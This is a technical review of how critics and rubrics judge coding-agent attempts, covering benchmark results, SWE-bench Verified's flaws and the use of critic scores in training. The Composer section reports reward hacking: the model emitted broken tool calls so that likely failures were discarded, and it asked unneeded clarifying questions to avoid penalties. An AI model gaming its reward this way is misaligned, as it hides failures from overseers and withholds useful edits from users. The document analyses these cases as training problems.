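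Ideally, the score would equal the value of the unfinished attempt. But choosing within a group only requires scores that rank the attempts correctly. If every score in the group is 0.2 too high, the ranking doesn't change.

The model that writes the criteria also receives notes from earlier tasks. A stronger model wrote these notes by studying cases where the criteria ranked attempts differently from the test results, and Yao and colleagues kept a note only if it improved the ranking. The method therefore still depends on known outcomes, but from other tasks. Over half of the retrieved notes came from the same code repository as the current bug.

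The table shows success on SWE-bench Verified when each method had eight candidates to choose from.

| How the attempt is chosen | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| OpenHands' fixed rubrics | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 62.8% | 65.6% |
| Criteria based on the finished attempts | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| CER, up to 60 steps | 67.6% | 71.4% |

CER used 65% fewer tokens than the next-best method with Nemotron and 7% fewer with Qwen. This lead combines better judging with better search, because CER also determines where the agent continues, while the other methods select from a fixed set of finished attempts.

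The fixed rubrics did no better than chance. Here a language model applied them directly, so the result doesn't measure the trained OpenHands critic. It does show that a feature can correlate with failure across a benchmark without helping to choose between attempts at one task. Hard bugs probably lead to both more incomplete work and more failures. That would create a large difference in success rates between attempts with and without incomplete work, even if this feature were little help in picking the best attempt at a given bug.

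Agentic Rubrics often couldn't identify a single best attempt, because two or more attempts tied for the top score on 57% of tasks with Nemotron and 89% with Qwen. Both models wrote their own checklists in this comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues had found that weaker models write less useful checklists, so the test probably understates how well the method works when a stronger model writes them.

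CER's scores can't be compared between different points in the same attempt. When Yao and colleagues scored single attempts every ten steps, the mean score rose from 0.43 at step 10 to 0.85 at step 100, although the outcomes were the same. Cross-entropy rose from 0.76 to 3.51, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 0.5. If training used the change in score as credit, most steps would look helpful because the attempt had grown longer. The reward model that Yuan and colleagues used as a critic had a similar problem.

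Yao and colleagues avoid this in reinforcement learning by scoring all attempts at the same point, after 40 steps. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote criteria for each training task from earlier attempts with known test results, and a program adjusted the criteria's weights to match those results. This raised the share of pairs of attempts ranked correctly from 66% to 73%. The check used new pairs drawn from the same attempts, so the 73% may be too high for new attempts. During training, the scores agreed with the tests on only 60.9% of pairs with different outcomes, counting ties as errors.

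Even so, a 9-billion-parameter agent trained on these scores solved 51.6% of held-out problems, compared with 49.7% for one trained on test results from complete attempts and 44.5% for the untrained model. Training on the scores also used 52.7% fewer tokens than training on test results, not counting the earlier attempts or the work of writing the criteria. The margins of error are about one point and exclude variation between training runs, so the reduction in tokens is better established than the gain in accuracy.

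The scores probably make up for their inaccuracy by providing a signal more often. In 44% of the groups that CER sampled, all eight attempts would have had the same final result, but CER's scores still differed enough to train on 83% of those groups. It is harder to tell whether those differences were correct, because pass-or-fail results can't rank attempts that all passed or all failed.

Cutting attempts off earlier made the signal worse. In one of the three training splits, the agent solved 52.7% of test problems when the judge scored attempts after 40 steps, 49.8% after 30, and about 48% after 10 or 20. The median attempt began editing code at step 22 and checking its edits at step 28, so at the 10- and 20-step cutoffs the judge had little to read besides the agent's search for the bug.

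## How accurate rubric-trained critics are and where they transfer

Rubric labels are worth the effort only if they help the OpenHands critic predict success. Wang and colleagues tested its predictions on 1,547 segments of real use with a known merge decision, 1,083 of which also had a survival label. They also ran it on attempts at SWE-bench Verified and used the test results to check whether its predictions could help select among several attempts or decide when an agent should stop.

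### Predicting merges and code survival

The table shows each critic's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The two production critics in each column learned to predict that column's label.

| Training data | Merge | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| With production outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 |
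| With production outcomes and rubrics | 0.58 | 0.69 |

An AUC of 0.69 means that if one segment's code survived and another's didn't, the critic gives the first a higher score 69% of the time. The two segments usually come from different users and projects, so the critic may be partly recognising the kinds of work that tend to survive. Production data rarely include two attempts at the same task, so they can't show how well the critic would compare such attempts.

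About 54% of the paper's test segments count as successes. At the cutoff used for the paper's precision and recall figures, the best critic accepts 87% of the successes (recall), and 60% of the segments it accepts are successes (precision). Out of 100 segments, it would accept 47 successes and 31 failures, and reject 7 successes and 15 failures, thus accepting two-thirds of the failures. That is better than accepting every segment, but not by enough to replace a reviewer.

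If the segments were independent, the standard error of these AUCs would be about 0.016. The segments come from only 386 conversations, so the real uncertainty is larger, and the gain from 0.65 to 0.69 is suggestive at best.

### How much depends on the label

The AUC of 0.69 comes from counting a segment as a success only if every traced line survives. Wang and colleagues trained two other versions with rubrics. One counted a segment as a success if at least half the traced lines survived, and its AUC was 0.54. The other used regression to predict the fraction of lines that survived, and its AUC was 0.51, close to guessing.

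This drop is large given that moving the cutoff to one half changes the label of at most 31% of the segments, since at least 69% of the survival labels are exactly 1. One possible reason is that the lower cutoff relabels many partial failures as successes and leaves the critic few failures to learn from. The test may also favour the strictest critic. All the survival critics seem to be tested on the same label, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether that label requires full survival. If it does, only the strictest of the three critics was trained on the label it was tested on. They also report no repeated training runs, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

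Without rubrics, survival and merge labels perform almost equally, at 0.65 and 0.64. Wang and colleagues write that survival gives "consistently better discrimination" than merging, and OpenHands presents the comparison as 0.69 against 0.58, but the evidence for survival's advantage comes from the critics trained with rubrics. Among those, only one of the three survival critics beats the merge critic, and part of its lead comes from rubrics lowering the merge critic's score.

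The two AUCs also come from different tests, since one measures how well a critic predicts survival and the other how well it predicts merging. SWE-bench Verified tests both critics against the same label. With rubrics, the survival critic picked a successful attempt 73.8% of the time and the merge critic 72.1%, a difference of two or three tasks, while the merge critic had a slightly higher AUC (0.64 against 0.62). Survival may still be the better label because it assigns credit to individual segments, but these results are weak evidence for that.

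Whether a patch gets merged would be hard to predict even with a perfect critic. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers review old patches without being told where the patches came from. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had already merged, so much of a merge decision depends on who reviews the patch.

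### Why benchmark training didn't carry over

The critic trained only on benchmark attempts did no better than guessing on production outcomes. METR's study suggests part of the reason. Project maintainers reviewed patches that five language models had written and that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR estimates that about half of such patches would not be merged, even after adjusting for how strict the maintainers were with human-written patches. Some patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the bug. A critic that learns only from test results gets no labels for most of these faults.

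This can't be the whole explanation, though. Suppose 60% of attempts pass the tests and maintainers would merge half of those. The benchmark critic's AUC for test results was 0.59, so its AUC for merging would still be about 0.55 even if its scores didn't help predict which passing attempts maintainers would merge. Its actual AUCs of 0.48 and 0.45 suggest that its weak ability to predict test results didn't transfer either. A likely cause is the change from fixing bugs alone to doing varied work with users.

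### Choosing among eight attempts

For the selection test, the OpenHands agent made eight attempts at each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, four using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four using Claude Opus 4.5. Each critic scored all eight attempts and selected the one with the highest score. The best critic selected a successful attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random selection.

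That gain applies only to the 148 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed. On the other 352, all eight attempts had the same result, so the critic's choice made no difference. Over all 500 tasks, the critic scored 77.8% and random choice scored 73.2%, a gain of 4.6 points.

The same figures imply that all eight attempts passed on about 280 tasks and none passed on about 72. Perfect selection would have scored 85.6%, so the critic achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement. Reporting the mixed tasks separately is reasonable because they are the only ones where the choice of attempt affects the result. For a developer deciding whether to pay for eight attempts, the overall gain of 4.6 points is more relevant.

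The benchmark-only critic picked a success 45.6% of the time, 12 points below chance, even though its AUC on the benchmark was above 0.5. A critic can raise its AUC by scoring easy tasks above hard ones, but that doesn't help it choose between attempts at the same task. OpenHands' earlier critic learned from test results and still improved on random choice, so training on them doesn't always produce a bad selector.

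### Moving from one agent to another

Wang and colleagues also tested selection on each language model's attempts separately. The table shows the change, in percentage points, compared with choosing one of four attempts at random. In the last column, the four attempts come from both models. All the critics except the first were trained on production survival labels.

| Critic | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Both together |
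|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −13.6 |
| Outcomes, no rubrics | +7.0 | −8.1 | +10.9 |
| Rubrics, full survival | +3.9 | +2.6 | +14.8 |
| Rubrics, half survival | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.0 |
| Rubrics, regression | +1.8 | +0.4 | −10.3 |

The critic without rubrics improved results with Sonnet but worsened them with Opus. Wang and colleagues conclude that a few thousand outcome labels led it to rely on quirks of particular models, and that rubrics made the critic more robust. The results are consistent with this, since only the version with rubrics and full survival has measured gains clearly above zero in every column. But its gains within a single model, +3.9 and +2.6, are small, and neither can be distinguished from zero because each test used at most 148 tasks, which gives a standard error of nearly four points or more.

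The last column is harder to reconcile with the others. The half-survival critic gained almost nothing on either model alone but 14 points on the two together. The regression critic gained slightly on each model but lost 10 points on the mixture. If the critics' scores reflected the quality of individual attempts, the mixed results should be closer to the separate ones.

A simpler explanation is that the critics can tell the two models apart and prefer one. If one model always solves a task and the other never does, a critic that prefers the first will be correct every time. Wang and colleagues don't report how often each model succeeded on the 148 tasks, but we can check this explanation against their other numbers. Suppose the weaker model succeeded 45.6% of the time, the same rate two of the critics reached with eight attempts. The stronger model must then have succeeded 70.2% of the time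 for the average to be 57.9%. The table compares the critics' results with those a fixed preference for one model would produce, assuming random draws from the eight attempts.

| How the attempt is chosen | From 2 | From 4 | From 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the weaker model (calculated) | 50.9% | 46.0% | 45.6% |
| Benchmark-only critic | 49.2% | 44.2% | 45.6% |
| Always the stronger model (calculated) | 64.9% | 69.8% | 70.2% |
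| Rubrics, half survival | 66.9% | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Rubrics, full survival | 66.7% | 72.6% | 73.8% |

The match is close, and by this estimate about 12 of the 15.9 points come from preferring the stronger model and fewer than 4 from judging its attempts. That agrees with the small gains on each model alone, but it is an inference that the models' separate success rates would settle. Preferring the stronger model is a real skill if the critic does it by recognizing better work, but a developer who already knows which model is stronger can get that part of the gain without a critic.

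It is also a narrow test of transfer, because both models come from Anthropic and ran inside the OpenHands agent with the same tools and log format. How the critic would score another company's model, or an agent with different tools, is unknown. Reasoning critics kept more of their accuracy on unfamiliar maths problems than ordinary critics did, but this critic predicts in a single pass, so that result may not apply to it.

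### Stopping early

Making eight attempts takes a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues also tried making them one at a time and accepting the first that scored above 0.5. They averaged the results over 100 random orderings of the eight attempts. Gains are again in points over random choice on the 148 mixed tasks.

| Critic | Best of eight | Early stopping | Attempts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts only | −12.3 | +12.9 | 5.12 |
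| Outcomes, no rubrics | +5.7 | +19.1 | 1.76 |
| Rubrics, regression | −12.3 | +12.8 | 4.80 |
| Rubrics, full survival | +15.9 | +17.7 | 1.35 |

The main result is in the last row, a gain of 17.7 points with 83% fewer attempts than making all eight. The critic without rubrics gained slightly more but used more attempts, so rubrics helped here mainly by reducing the number of attempts.

The first row makes the whole column difficult to interpret. A rule that accepted attempts without regard to quality would score the same as random choice, however many attempts it made. But the benchmark-only critic gained 12.9 points, even though it picks worse than chance when it sees all eight attempts, and the regression critic gained almost the same amount. The two tests use different parts of the scores, so a critic might give its highest scores to bad attempts and still put most bad attempts below 0.5.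 It would be odd for two poor critics to do this to the same degree, and a difference between the two tests' baselines would also explain the gains.

The best critic's 17.7-point gain is also surprising. If it used 1.35 attempts on average, it must have accepted the first attempt at least 65% of the time, which gives the same result as having no critic. The entire gain has to come from the other 35% or less, where moving on to a later attempt would have to turn a failure into a success about half the time and never turn a success into a failure. That is a high rate for a critic with an AUC of 0.62, and the result is even better than when the same critic chooses from all eight attempts. Until the raw success rates are available, the gain is weaker evidence than the selection results.

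The 83% saving also assumes a baseline of eight attempts per task. Compared with making a single attempt, using the critic takes 35% more attempts on average. That average excludes the roughly 72 tasks that no attempt solved, where a good critic would reject every attempt up to the limit of eight.

### Choosing examples for fine-tuning

To test the critic as a filter for training data, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter coding model on three sets of 3,673 production segments and ran each resulting agent on SWE-bench Verified:

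| Training examples | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 233 | 46.6% |
| Chosen at random | 231 | 46.2% |
| Scored highest by the critic | 239 | 47.8% |
| All traced code survived | 252 | 50.4% |

They take the 47.8% as evidence that the critic's scores are a useful training signal. The critic's selection beat the original model by six tasks out of 500 (1.2 points) and random selection by eight, and both margins are well within sampling error. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve unchanged agent set-ups ten times each on the same benchmark. The best and worst scores of a single set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The 1.2-point gain is smaller than all of those ranges and would take many repeated runs to establish.

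Selecting by actual survival gained 3.8 points, or 19 tasks. This gain is more likely to be real, but it too could be partly luck, and its cause is unclear. Every segment in that set had produced a traceable commit, while the random set came from all production segments, many of which produced no code. Since most segments with a survival label have full survival, the filter may have helped mainly by selecting segments where the agent wrote code that somebody committed. Comparing against a random sample of segments with any survival label would have separated the two effects.

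A much better critic might exceed the 50.4% that Wang and colleagues call an approximate upper bound, because it could find better examples. The critic can search more than 150,000 segments, while the survival filter can use only the few thousand with known outcomes.

### What is wrong with SWE-bench Verified

The selection, early-stopping and fine-tuning results all rely on SWE-bench Verified's tests to determine which attempts succeeded. Those tests pass some incorrect solutions and fail some correct ones, and the benchmark has lost much of its standing during 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, where it previously estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks contained errors.

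Some tests reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In one, the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs, but the bug report describes only one.

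Other tests accept incorrect work. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests aimed at code and behaviour that the original tests had missed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, about one in five, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. One task required passwords to be converted to text before use. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provided formal specifications for all 500 tasks, with machine-checked proofs that a correct fix meets them. About a quarter of the patches by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every test violated the specification on some input.

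The models' training data also included some of the answers. OpenAI got several models to reproduce details of the original human fixes, and Claude Opus 4.5, which produced half the attempts in the critic's test, reproduced the code and comment that one fix had removed. If a test requires a specific function name, a model that has memorized the name can pass, while an equally good patch that uses a different name would fail.

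Faulty labels probably make the critic look worse at judging attempts than it is. If one in five passing patches is really wrong, and the critic scores those patches like other wrong ones, a true AUC of 0.65 would measure as 0.62. The effect on selection could be larger, because agents solve the 148 mixed tasks inconsistently, and OpenAI looked for faults among tasks of that kind. On a task with an arbitrary hidden requirement, the difference between a pass and a failure may be luck or memory. A critic can't detect luck, but it gets credit for memory if it prefers the model that has the better one.

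Switching to SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark's intended successor, wouldn't solve the problem. OpenAI had recommended it, and its tasks are larger, but in July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings without labels for individual tasks, so other researchers can't simply drop the broken ones and recalculate their results. Yu and colleagues did release their stronger tests, and running the critic's 4,000 benchmark attempts through them would show how much of its gain remains.

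## What happens when agents are trained or filtered by these signals

Even the best OpenHands critic accepts about two-thirds of the failed segments in its production test. The harm from these mistakes depends on how developers use the critic's score. During training, the score can serve as a baseline, replace part of the return, or become the reward. Outside training, it can determine which runs a person sees.

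### Why a baseline's errors cancel

Let $b(s)$ be any number that depends on the state but not on the action taken there. Subtracting it from the return changes the expected policy gradient by the average of $b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the policy's actions, and this average is zero:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) = b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

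The first step works because the gradient of $\log \pi$ is the gradient of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$, which cancels the probability in front. The last step works because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are. Schulman and colleagues prove the same result for a baseline that also depends on earlier states and actions, so the result also holds for a critic that reads the whole history.

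In the bug-fixing example, the agent wrote a test 80% of the time (and then succeeded 70% of the time) and otherwise started a rewrite (and succeeded 20% of the time). Suppose the policy's only parameter is $p$, the probability of writing the test. The gradient of the log-probability is $1/p$ for the test and $-1/(1-p)$ for the rewrite, so the expected gradient is

$$0.8 \times \frac{0.7 - b}{0.8} - 0.2 \times \frac{0.2 - b}{0.2} = (0.7 - b) - (0.2 - b) = 0.5$$

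The baseline cancels out on average, and training makes the test more likely whatever the critic predicts. But a wrong prediction usually makes the gradient noisier. If the critic predicts 0.9 for this state when the true value is 0.6, the variance of the gradient from a single attempt roughly doubles, from about 1.6 to 3.3, so the program needs about twice as many attempts for the same precision.

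### Why bootstrapped errors don't cancel

With $\lambda$ below 1, GAE also uses the critic's predictions for later states, which depend on the action. Suppose $\lambda = 0$ and the critic correctly predicts 0.7 after the test but predicts 0.8 after the rewrite, where the true value is 0.2. The expected gradient becomes $0.7 - 0.8 = -0.1$, so training makes the rewrite more likely, and collecting more attempts doesn't help. If both predictions were too high by the same amount, the errors would cancel as they do in a baseline. Errors do harm when they differ between the states that follow different actions, and critics trained on final results are poor at comparing those states.

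*SeeUPO* (2026) gives a limit on the damage. If no prediction is off by more than $\epsilon$, the bias in a GAE advantage is at most

$$\epsilon\,\frac{1 + \gamma - 2\gamma\lambda}{1 - \gamma\lambda}$$

This includes an error of up to $\epsilon$ from the baseline, which doesn't affect the expected gradient. For an attempt with $D$ actions left and no discount, the same reasoning limits the rest of the error to $\epsilon(1 - \lambda^{D-1})$. If the critic is never off by more than 0.1 and 50 actions remain, this limit is 0.092 with $\lambda = 0.95$, 0.039 with $\lambda = 0.99$ and zero with $\lambda = 1$.

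### When the score becomes the reward

In both of these uses, the tests still supply the reward. If the critic's score replaces them, each score is the attempt's true success $q$ plus an error $e$, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[q] + \mathbb{E}[e]$$

The critic's errors don't cancel out, because they depend on what the agent does. An agent can therefore raise its reward either by solving more tasks or by making attempts that the critic overrates. Picking the attempt with the highest critic score out of eight also favours overrated attempts, but only among those the agent already makes. Training repeats this selection over many updates and can move the agent towards attempts unlike any in the critic's training data.

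A critic that is good at selecting among finished attempts can still fail as a training reward. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two critics that raised success on SWE-bench Verified by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used for selection. An agent trained on the first critic's scores improved steadily, while training on the second critic's scores became unstable and collapsed. The first critic had an AUC 0.095 higher and was three times better calibrated, meaning its scores were closer to the actual rates of success.

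Shum and colleagues attribute this to both differences. But their training method, like GRPO, compares attempts at the same task, so overestimating every score by the same amount would not affect training. Errors that vary between attempts are a more likely cause, though two critics aren't enough to settle this.

The final reward still includes the tests. An attempt earns the critic's score, between 0 and 1, plus 1 if it passes the tests, or minus 0.5 if the agent never finishes. A failing attempt therefore can't earn more than a passing one, and the critic mainly ranks attempts that have the same test result. Training with this reward led to a success rate of 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% using the tests alone. The table gives success rates on four other benchmarks.

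| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and critic | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Critic alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated critic alone | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

Gains of two or three points could partly be luck, but the losses in the last row are too large to be explained that way. On SWE-bench Verified, the good critic alone produced faster progress than the tests at first but weaker results later, as one would expect if the agent gradually encountered the critic's errors.

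No one has published results from using the OpenHands critic to supply the reward. Wang and colleagues used it only to select examples for fine-tuning. They warn that relying on its scores alone could lead to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. They recommend keeping people involved and watching for drift in the scores.

### How Composer avoided bad rewards

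Cursor's Composer learns from users' reactions instead of a critic's predictions, but a program still has to turn those reactions into numbers. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer learned to exploit that step.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to emit a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward. If accepted work receives a reward of 1, rejected work receives −1, and Composer succeeds at a hard request 20% of the time, a real attempt averages −0.6, compared with 0 for a broken call.

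Examples with broken calls were discarded, so they can't have reinforced those calls directly. A likely explanation is that failures made valid calls less probable on hard requests, and since probabilities sum to 1, broken calls became more probable. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. With the same rewards of 1 for an accepted edit and −1 for a rejected one, and 0 for a question, asking would have the higher expected reward whenever an edit had less than a 50% chance of being accepted, even if the request was perfectly clear. Some questions are useful, so Cursor didn't want to eliminate them, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the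 share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, though Jackson and colleagues don't describe the new formula.

In both cases, Composer could avoid a penalty by preventing its failure from being counted. The code-survival label in the OpenHands data has a similar gap, because a segment without a traceable commit gets no label. An agent rewarded for survival might learn to leave risky work uncommitted.

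Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use gives a model more opportunities to cheat but makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users are trying to get something done and object when the model doesn't help, so each attempted hack serves as a bug report. Cursor also uses real interactions because a simulator can reproduce a computer much more faithfully than a user.

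The argument works for failures that users notice and developers learn about. A user who receives a needless question may well be annoyed, but the reward kept favouring questions until Cursor saw the drop in edits. A security flaw that no user notices wouldn't lead to a bug report.

In the test on real users described earlier, the updated Composer's edits persisted more often and drew fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and its responses took 10.3% less time. But persistence counts only the edits that Composer makes, so avoiding risky edits can raise it. For example, if 90% of edits persist on 80 easy requests and 40% persist on 20 hard ones, overall persistence is 80%. If Composer asked questions on all the hard requests instead, persistence would rise to 90%, but users would get eight fewer useful edits. The drop in dissatisfied follow-ups is some evidence that persistence didn't rise this way.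 Comparing how often each version made an edit would be a more direct check, but Cursor doesn't report those rates.

### Filtering runs before a person sees them

OpenHands uses its critic to filter live work. The critic scores a run before the agent pushes any code, and a low score can stop the run or make the agent try again, to keep broken attempts from reaching a human reviewer (Wang and Smith, 2026, *The Verification Stack*). Wang and Smith describe the critic as highly accurate on production outcomes, but this overstates its performance, since its AUC is 0.69.

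The feature is experimental, and users have to turn it on. According to OpenHands' documentation, the critic normally scores the work when the agent sends a message or finishes a task. If the user also enables automatic retries, the agent tries to improve work that scores below 0.6, up to three times by default.

Filtering affects the data available for training the next critic. By the earlier estimate, out of 100 segments the critic would accept 31 failures and reject 22 segments, 7 of them successes. People go on to merge or discard the accepted work, so its outcomes can reveal the 31 failures. A run that the critic stops never becomes a pull request, so nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded. Later outcomes would therefore come mostly from runs the critic had passed, and its wrong rejections would go uncorrected. OpenHands hasn't reported this effect, but it follows from how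 the labels are produced. Retries lose less information, because the agent continues from the rejected work and some of that code may survive to the merge.

Researchers call this the problem of **selective labels**. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues study it in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019), which covers decisions such as lending, where a bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan. They show that outcomes collected under a fixed cutoff aren't enough to correct the model behind the cutoff. If the first model wrongly rejects a whole group, the bank never collects the repayment data that would reveal the error.

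Retraining can even make the model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which, in lending terms, every applicant would repay. A feature $x$ is $1$ for 10% of applicants and $-1$ for the other 90%. The model predicts repayment with probability $\sigma(\theta x)$, where $\theta$ can be anything from 0 to a fixed maximum, so raising the prediction for one group lowers it for the other. If the bank saw everyone's outcomes, the best setting would be $\theta = 0$. But with any positive $\theta$, the bank rejects the larger group. It then sees outcomes only for the smaller group, all of whom repay, so retraining pushes $\theta$ to its maximum.

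If that maximum is 5, the model puts the chance of repayment below 1% for the rejected 90%, yet it looks almost perfect on the recorded outcomes. A real critic has far more parameters, so an error about one kind of run needn't spread to others, but it too would have no outcomes from the rejected runs to correct the error.

OpenHands can still have a language model mark the rubric features of rejected runs, and benchmark tests still give results, but neither is a good substitute for production outcomes. Most rubric features had little relation to those outcomes, and the critic trained only on benchmark attempts did no better than guessing on real work.

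### Letting a random share through

A more direct remedy is to ignore the filter occasionally. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payments company Stripe did this with fraud detection. Stripe blocked payments with a fraud score above 50, and a blocked payment can't produce a complaint from the cardholder. When Stripe retrained its model a year later on only the payments that had gone through, the new model was clearly worse.

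To fix this, Stripe let through a random 5% of the payments that the model would have blocked and gave each one a weight of 20 in training. In Manapat's example, 100,000 payments score above 50, and 5,000 of them go through. If 1,000 of those are legitimate, Stripe can estimate that the filter would wrongly block about 20,000. A refined version lets through more payments near the cutoff, where the model is least certain, and very few with extreme scores. It then weights each payment by one divided by its chance of getting through.

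The same method could work for a coding critic, but scarce labels would make it slow. With the proportions above, the critic would reject 220 of every 1,000 runs. Releasing a random 10% of those would give 22 runs, of which about seven would succeed. The estimate would then be 70 wrong rejections, with a standard error of about 22. But only 6% of the OpenHands segments have a known merge outcome, so the 22 released runs would produce about one label, and collecting 22 labels would take roughly 17,000 runs. Asking users about the released runs would be much faster.

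Valdrighi and colleagues have the developer set a lower and an upper limit on each rejected case's chance of success, then train the model against the worst case within those limits, which doesn't require releasing any rejected cases. They prove that the share of rejected cases and the width of the range limit how far the resulting update can be from the update with complete labels. This guarantee is useful only if the developer knows enough to set narrow limits, and releasing a random sample of rejected cases is one way to learn enough.

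### Why OpenAI trains two kinds of code checker

OpenAI separates the automatic checks it uses to train its coding models from the code reviewer it gives to developers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) explains that a training check should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises false alarms, whereas the reviewer should put avoiding false alarms first, because developers will stop using it if too many of its comments are wrong. The training check can also use extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to infer what the developer wanted. The reviewer has to work with incomplete instructions and unfamiliar conventions.

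Trębacz and colleagues judge a comment by its expected benefit. Let $p$ be the chance that the comment is correct, $S$ the cost it saves if so, $V$ the cost of checking it, and $F$ the damage done by a false alarm. The comment is then worth

$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

Suppose catching a real bug saves 30 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 15. A comment with a 60% chance of being correct saves an average of $18 - 10 - 6 = 2$ minutes. At 40%, the average is $12 - 10 - 9 = -7$ minutes, so the reviewer should leave the comment out. An automatic check during training takes no developer's time, so it can use a lower threshold.

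Reward hacking is another reason to separate the training check from the deployed reviewer. A coding model that over-optimises for its training check may learn overly cautious or stylised habits that make its code harder to review. If the same checker did both jobs, tricks that earned reward in training would also get past review in deployment. Trębacz and colleagues present this as a risk and don't report an experiment comparing one checker with two.

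The separation is also incomplete, because the code generator and the deployed reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, so they could share blind spots. OpenAI watches for this by comparing how developers respond to the reviewer's comments on code written by its coding agent, Codex, and on code written by people. Developers changed the code after 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and after 53% of comments on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that the two sets of pull requests differ. The comparison can't detect a shared blind spot, because it counts only problems the reviewer commented on.
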